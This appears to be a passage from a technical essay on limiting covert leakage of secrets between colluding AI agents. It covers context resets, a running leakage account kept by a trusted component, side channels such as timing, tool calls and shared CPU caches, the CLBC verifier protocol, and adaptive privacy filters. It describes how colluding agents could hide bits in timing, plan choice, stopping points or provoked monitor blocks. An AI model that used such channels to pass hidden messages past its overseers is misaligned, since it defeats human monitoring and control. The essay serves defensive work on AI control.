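The third step can reduce m below the size of the form. Only bits about the secret count toward the cap, so a field that the trusted process fills from public task records adds nothing, however long it is. The task's original instructions can also be kept in full if whoever wrote them didn't know the secret. But if the process summarises the sender's messages, its output depends on them and can carry over any signals in the phrases it copies, so every bit of that output counts.

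Resetting receivers at different times fails because they can remind one another of what they knew. Suppose the owner clears one receiver after messages 100, 200 and 300, and another after messages 150, 250 and 350. Each can pass what it knows to the other before its own reset and get it back afterwards, so the information survives every reset.

The owner should also fix the reset times in advance. If an agent can reset at any point in a block of 100 messages, its choice can carry up to 6.6 bits, which a receiver may be able to read from the next block's timestamps. The owner should delete old versions of the form too. After 100 resets, 100 saved copies of an 8-bit form can carry up to 800 bits, so the cap no longer limits a receiver that can read them all.

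For the last step, suppose the owner of the 128-bit key allows the receiver to hold 20 bits at a time.

| Carry-over (bits) | Most messages between resets |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,770 |
| 8 | about 1,660 |
| 16 | about 550 |
| 20 or more | none |

Carry-over and messages count against the same budget, so each bit added to the form reduces the number of messages allowed between resets by about 138. A 230-token summary would exceed the whole budget many times over.

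When the secret is a yes/no diagnosis and the receiver's accuracy is capped at 55%, a single message uses up the allowed leakage, so the owner has to reset the context after every message and let nothing about the secret carry over. Even then, if the receiver acts on each hint, anyone who can see those actions can combine the hints.

### The cost to long tasks

A reset doesn't disrupt any work if the task is already over. Chen and colleagues used tasks that took an average of 19 rounds for coding, 30 for web research and 59 for office work. If each round brought one message from the sender, a typical task would finish before a reset at 100 messages, and the owner could clear the receiver's context between tasks.

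Clearing memory between tasks can still hurt agents that learn from one task to the next. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that operates mobile phones on 40 tasks. Removing its long-term memory of earlier tasks reduced the share it solved within three attempts from 45% to 25%. The difference is eight tasks, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Losing information in the middle of a task is often worse. Chen and colleagues chose 200 tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped the agent partway through each task, replaced its history with a summary a tenth as long, and let it continue. It solved 56.7% of the tasks with an average summariser and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. These figures may overstate the loss, because the agent could take no more steps than one successful run had needed, and even an agent with its full history might sometimes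 need more. But the summaries were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and an 8-bit form would preserve far less.

The damage depended on where the agent kept its progress.

| How far into the task | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

In web research, the agent's findings existed mainly in its history, so summarizing late risked losing more of them. In coding, much of the progress was in the files. Agents that continued at the 75% point with the files but no summary solved 71.9% of tasks, only 14 points less than those with a summary. An owner could therefore clear a coding agent's context with fairly little loss in performance, but this limits leakage only if the files can't carry the secret, and program files have plenty of room for one.

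Failed runs in which the summary had left out something critical repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often. Repeated work may mean more messages from the sender. Those extra messages wouldn't change the cap on what the receiver holds, but they would leak more to an outsider who keeps the whole transcript.

In *HyMem* (2026), removing the agent's memory management also lowered its success rate by 9.0 percentage points on a web research benchmark and by 18.6 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

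Some forgetting is harmless or even useful. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) deleted all of an agent's earlier reasoning on a set of 80 tasks and reports that the average score rose from 0.63 to 0.72. Most of the gain came from security and web tasks, while coding hardly changed. The experiment removed the agent's own reasoning, but a reset that bounds leakage must also remove the sender's messages. In *Remember When It Matters*, an agent that saw its entire memory bank at every step scored 2.8 points lower on average than one that saw only selected items. Both results suggest that agents can do without much of what they carry over, so the carry-over could be smaller, though neither paper tested one small enough to count in single bits.

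Agents already lose part of their history for reasons unrelated to secrets. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine and says systems start it well before the context is full, because models perform worse on very long inputs. But the timing that suits the task may not suit the leakage budget. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises compaction at fixed intervals because it often interrupts unfinished work and erases information the model still needs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) says compacting more often means more waiting, since the agent stops while a model writes the summary. Filling in a short form would take less time, but the owner would still have to either accept some badly timed resets or count the bits that a flexible schedule can reveal.

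Resets suit a receiver that can handle each message independently. In the fixed-format task with 16 routes, the receiver routes each incident without reference to the last one, so the owner could clear its context after every message without affecting its work. A research agent that has to combine findings from hundreds of pages can't work from an 8-bit form. For that agent, it would be better to replace the secret regularly or keep it from the sender.

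## Keeping a running account and acting when it is spent

Enforcing a limit on the total leak requires a running count, because nobody can tell from the messages alone when the limit is near. Suppose the owner of the 128-bit key allows 20 bits to leak over the life of the key and counts 0.0072 bits for every message. The total reaches the limit after about 2,770 messages, a little over a quarter of the full 10,000.

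### The account step by step

A colluding agent could falsify an account that it kept itself, so a trusted component between the agents should keep it.

1. Name the secret and everyone who may pool information about it. The account belongs to the secret, so it continues from one episode to the next and covers every agent that holds the secret. The list of receivers should be generous, because agents meant to work in isolation may find a way to communicate, as those in OpenAI's July 2026 test did.
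2. Set the total according to the harm it could do. Twenty bits leave the receiver at least 108 bits short of the key on average, but they would be far too many for a yes/no diagnosis.
3. Before delivering each message, add its charge to the total and save the new figure. If the component crashes between saving and delivering, it has overcharged by one message. If it delivered first, a crash could erase the charge for a message the receiver already has.
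4. Add charges for everything else the receiver can observe, such as timing and tool calls.
5. Stop before any message whose charge would take the total past the limit.

If three senders know the same key and write to one receiver, they share the 20 bits, which allows about 920 messages each. Fixing these shares in advance is simplest. If a sender could pass on its unused messages, the number it passed on might depend on the key.

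The charge should be an upper limit on the leak, because a best guess may be too low. When a new test raises the charge, the owner should apply the higher figure to past messages too. Tailor treats a change of model as a reason to repeat the security tests, and the owner should review the charge then as well.

Because the 20 bits are an average, a sender could stay within the budget and still reveal the whole key in about 15% of episodes. The risk is much lower if the owner knows that each message is a separate hint that is right 55% of the time. In that case, even a receiver that can try 2⁴⁸ candidate keys has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

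### Channels other than messages

The owner can either close each channel besides the text or add the amount it could leak to the running total. Without better evidence, the owner has to calculate that amount by assuming that the sender uses every available choice to convey the secret.

| Channel | How to close it | Charge per message if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Release messages on a fixed schedule | log₂ of the number of possible delivery times |
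| Tool calls | Let the public task determine the tool and its inputs | log₂ of the number of permitted calls |
| Formatting | Rewrite every message in one standard form | log₂ of the number of equivalent forms |
| Actions in the environment | Keep their effects out of the receiver's view | log₂ of the number of visible outcomes |

These deductions are large. A free choice between two delivery times can carry one bit, so a 20-bit budget would last for 19 messages instead of 2,770. A test may justify a smaller deduction, but it has to measure how much the timing adds to what a receiver learns from the text, because the two could each look random and still reveal the key together.

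Even a complete log of messages and tool calls can miss a channel. In tests in October 2026, OpenAI found that agents in separate virtual machines could communicate through shared hardware when asked to, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

### An account with a gate

Tailor's protocol, CLBC, is meant to build such an account into the exchange itself. The sender submits each message in a package with its metadata, tool calls, timing and any actions in the environment. A small program called the verifier puts the package into a standard form and runs a fixed series of checks. It confirms which policy applies, where the public random numbers came from, how the message links to the previous one, and whether every field has a permitted value. It also requires a cryptographic proof, or a certificate from secure hardware,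 that ties these together. If any check fails, the package never enters the shared transcript.

The standard form removes choices that the task doesn't need. For example, a sender could list the same three fields in six orders, and the choice could carry up to 2.6 bits. The verifier accepts only one order, so this leak disappears.

Tailor then bounds the total leak by adding two amounts for every turn t:

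total leak ≤ Σ I(S; Zₜ | earlier turns) + Σ (timingₜ + toolsₜ + tokensₜ + environmentₜ).

Zₜ is a compact representation of what the message means. The first term is also conditioned on the task information and the public random numbers. The four terms in brackets limit what can still leak through the other channels. The proof uses the chain rule and assumes these four limits, so they have to be established separately. They also have to hold in combination, for the same reason that a timing charge has to allow for the text.

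The meaning of a message is hard to control when a task has several good answers. If the policy allows M equally acceptable plans, colluding agents can convey log₂ M bits through the choice of plan. With only two plans per message, a budget of 20 bits lasts for 20 messages. CLBC uses a public random number to choose the plan, which works only if the sender can't adjust the list of plans to get the one it wants.

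In Tailor's experiments, leakage varied greatly with the kind of task. The table covers five of the six kinds.

| Task | Decoder advantage | Exact task success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.02 | 92% |
| Joint decisions | 0.04 | 98% |
| Tool use | 0.13 | 60% |
| Negotiation | 0.35 | 84% |
| Planning | 0.35 | 67% |

In planning and negotiation, the advantage was seven times as large as in the running example.

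In a strict setting with synthetic tasks, the decoder advantage was zero and the estimated mutual information was at most 0.0636 bits. Tailor doesn't state whether this estimate applies to one turn or a whole transcript, so an owner can't multiply it by the number of messages to get a total. The estimate also isn't an upper limit on the leak. An estimate above zero could come from the upward bias of small samples or from a real leak that this decoder couldn't use.

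The figures from the stress test with an adaptive attacker are harder to reconcile. The largest decoder advantage was 0.05, but the worst-case information estimate was 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), enough to identify one of six options without error. The two figures may come from different runs or measure different things. Either way, the low advantage is little reassurance about how much information got through.

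Tailor's comparison with simpler defences also leaves it unclear how much the proofs contributed. Unfiltered messages gave an average decoder advantage of 0.315. Keeping the messages for a later audit gave the same figure, as expected, since the audit blocks nothing. A fixed set of fields without proofs reduced the average to zero and scored higher on usefulness than unfiltered messages (0.900 against 0.705). Tailor argues that the proofs matter against stronger attackers, which is plausible, but these averages provide no evidence for it.

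The proofs are slow as well. A fully proved turn took a median of 27.5 seconds, so 2,770 messages would take about 21 hours. A faster mode proves roughly one turn in six, and the others take about a third of a millisecond. The verifier still runs its other checks on every turn. But if a sender can predict which turns need a proof, it could wait for the other turns to commit any violation that only a proof would catch.

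CLBC is a single-author preprint, and its tests on real models used small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A more capable model might make better use of the choices that remain. Tailor also excludes physical side channels, so CLBC offers no protection against communication through shared hardware.

### Spending the budget unevenly

Deducting the same amount from the leak budget for every message may not suit every task. An owner might want to allow one unusually detailed message, deduct more for it, and keep the others short. When the agents need that message may depend on earlier replies, so nobody can list all the deductions in advance.

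Rogers, Roth and colleagues showed in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) that this flexibility affects which composition theorems an owner can use. Under the earlier theorems, an analyst could adapt the questions to previous answers but had to fix the number of questions and the ε for each before starting.

Rogers and colleagues prove that adding up the ε values actually spent gives a valid bound, however the analyst chose them. The advanced composition theorem isn't valid when applied to those values, because its margin for random variation is only large enough for a stopping point fixed in advance. An adversary can watch the privacy loss rise and fall and stop when it happens to be unusually high.

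The same problem arises in ordinary statistics. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If researchers run it after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first alarm, the chance rises to about 19%.

Rogers and colleagues define two tools for managing privacy loss when the amount allowed at each step can depend on earlier results. A privacy filter uses a total limit set in advance and, before each step, signals whether to continue or halt. It halts the process before the privacy loss exceeds that limit, except with a small probability δ. A privacy odometer needs no preset limit and gives an upper bound on the loss so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its readings are correct.

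An odometer's bound is looser because it has to hold wherever the owner decides to stop. Rogers and colleagues prove that no odometer can match the advanced theorem's rate in every case, but they add that the gap disappears at the very small values of δ normally used in privacy work. Their filter's bound grows at the same rate as the advanced theorem's, with larger constants.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that remaining cost for filters. Their filter adds up the squares of the ε values, including the one for the next message. If V is this sum, the exchange has to stop before

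√(2V ln(1/δ)) + V/2

exceeds the total ε. Suppose the total is 1, δ is one in a million, and each message has an ε of 0.0018. The filter allows about 10,800 messages, whereas plain addition allows 555. The owner could also send 5,000 such messages, then one with an ε of 0.1, and still have room for about 2,700 more at 0.0018.

In this example, an odometer gives a slightly higher figure than the filter. After 10,000 messages at 0.0018 each, the filter's formula gives 0.96. One of the odometers that Whitehouse and colleagues propose, set to give readings from message 100 onwards, gives 1.11.

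Charges measured in bits can simply be added. If they vary with the conversation, though, each charge has to be an upper bound on the leak given the particular messages that came before it. A bound that holds only on average over all conversations isn't enough, because the leak could be largest in the conversations with the lowest charges. If every charge meets this condition and no conversation's charges can total more than 20 bits, the average leak is at most 20 bits.

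### When the account itself leaks

Whitehouse and colleagues assume in their theorems that the next amount added to the account and the decision to stop depend on the confidential data only through outputs the receiver has already seen. An account that breaks this condition can itself become a covert channel.

Counting only correct hints against the balance can increase the leak. An accounting component that knows the key might do this because wrong hints mislead the receiver. But if the receiver can see the balance, it learns after every message whether the hint was right. It can then correct the wrong ones, which raises the leak from 0.0072 bits per message to one bit.

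Hiding the balance still leaves a leak, because the receiver can see when the exchange stops. If the exchange can stop after any of 2,770 messages, the stopping point can carry up to 11.4 bits, more than half the budget.

A monitor that blocks suspicious messages can create a similar leak. Blocking leaves a gap that depends on a message the receiver never saw, and a sender could provoke a block when it chose. Tailor's bound covers admitted messages, so an owner who uses CLBC must ensure that the timing term, or another entry in the account, also covers any rejection the receiver can notice.

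Charging by count avoids these problems. The component charges 0.0072 bits for every message, regardless of length, so everyone knows from the start that the exchange will stop after message 2,770. The stop therefore reveals nothing about the key. However, harmless messages use up the budget as fast as leaky ones.

The sender also must not be able to end the exchange early. If it can, the account has to cover the sender's choice of when to stop, and that leaves room for only about 1,330 messages. The owner can avoid this by requiring the same number of messages in every episode, even when the sender has nothing left to report.

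The amount deducted from the leak budget can safely differ between types of message if the receiver can see the type and the amount for each type is public. The receiver could then work out the remaining budget itself, so the balance tells it nothing new. The deduction for each message still has to include whatever the sender's choice of type reveals.

### When the budget runs out

Ending the exchange is the only response that keeps the total at 20 bits without further assumptions. Restarting the task doesn't restore the budget, because a new episode with the same key draws on the same budget. An owner who expects a task to need 10,000 messages can therefore tell before it begins that 20 bits won't be enough.

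Replacing the secret is usually the better response when it is a key or password, but some secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced. Each new, independently chosen key gets its own 20-bit allowance, so 10,000 messages would need four keys in all. If an old key still protects something valuable, its account has to stay open, because a sender that remembers the key can go on leaking it. Each later message then counts against both the old key and the new one.

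A context reset also lets the exchange continue, but after another 2,770 messages, anyone who kept both parts of the transcript could have up to 40 bits. The owner should restart the count only if nobody could have saved the earlier messages and nothing about the key survives the reset.

Narrowing the message format reduces what later messages add to the account but doesn't remove what earlier ones added, so the owner has to do it before the budget runs out. Suppose the owner switches after about 1,380 messages, when the account has reached 10 bits, to a format that leaks at most 0.001 bits per message. The remaining 10 bits then last for another 10,000 messages. Narrowing the format should be easier for routine reports than for planning or negotiation, where the useful content of a message is often a choice between several good options.

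The owner can also ask a person whether finishing the task is worth a larger leak. It would help to show that person the balance, an estimate of how many messages the task still needs, and the likely damage if the key gets out. The latest messages won't help much, since a slow leak can look like ordinary work. A warning at 15 bits, after about 2,080 messages, leaves nearly 700 messages in which to decide.

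The person's reply can leak information too. If they know the secret and the receiver can see whether they said yes or no, the owner should add one bit to the account for the answer and count any delay as timing. Edits need similar care because text pasted in after the checks bypasses them. Tailor requires human edits to enter the transcript as separate events with their own fixed format. If nobody has replied by the time the account reaches 20 bits, the exchange should stop.
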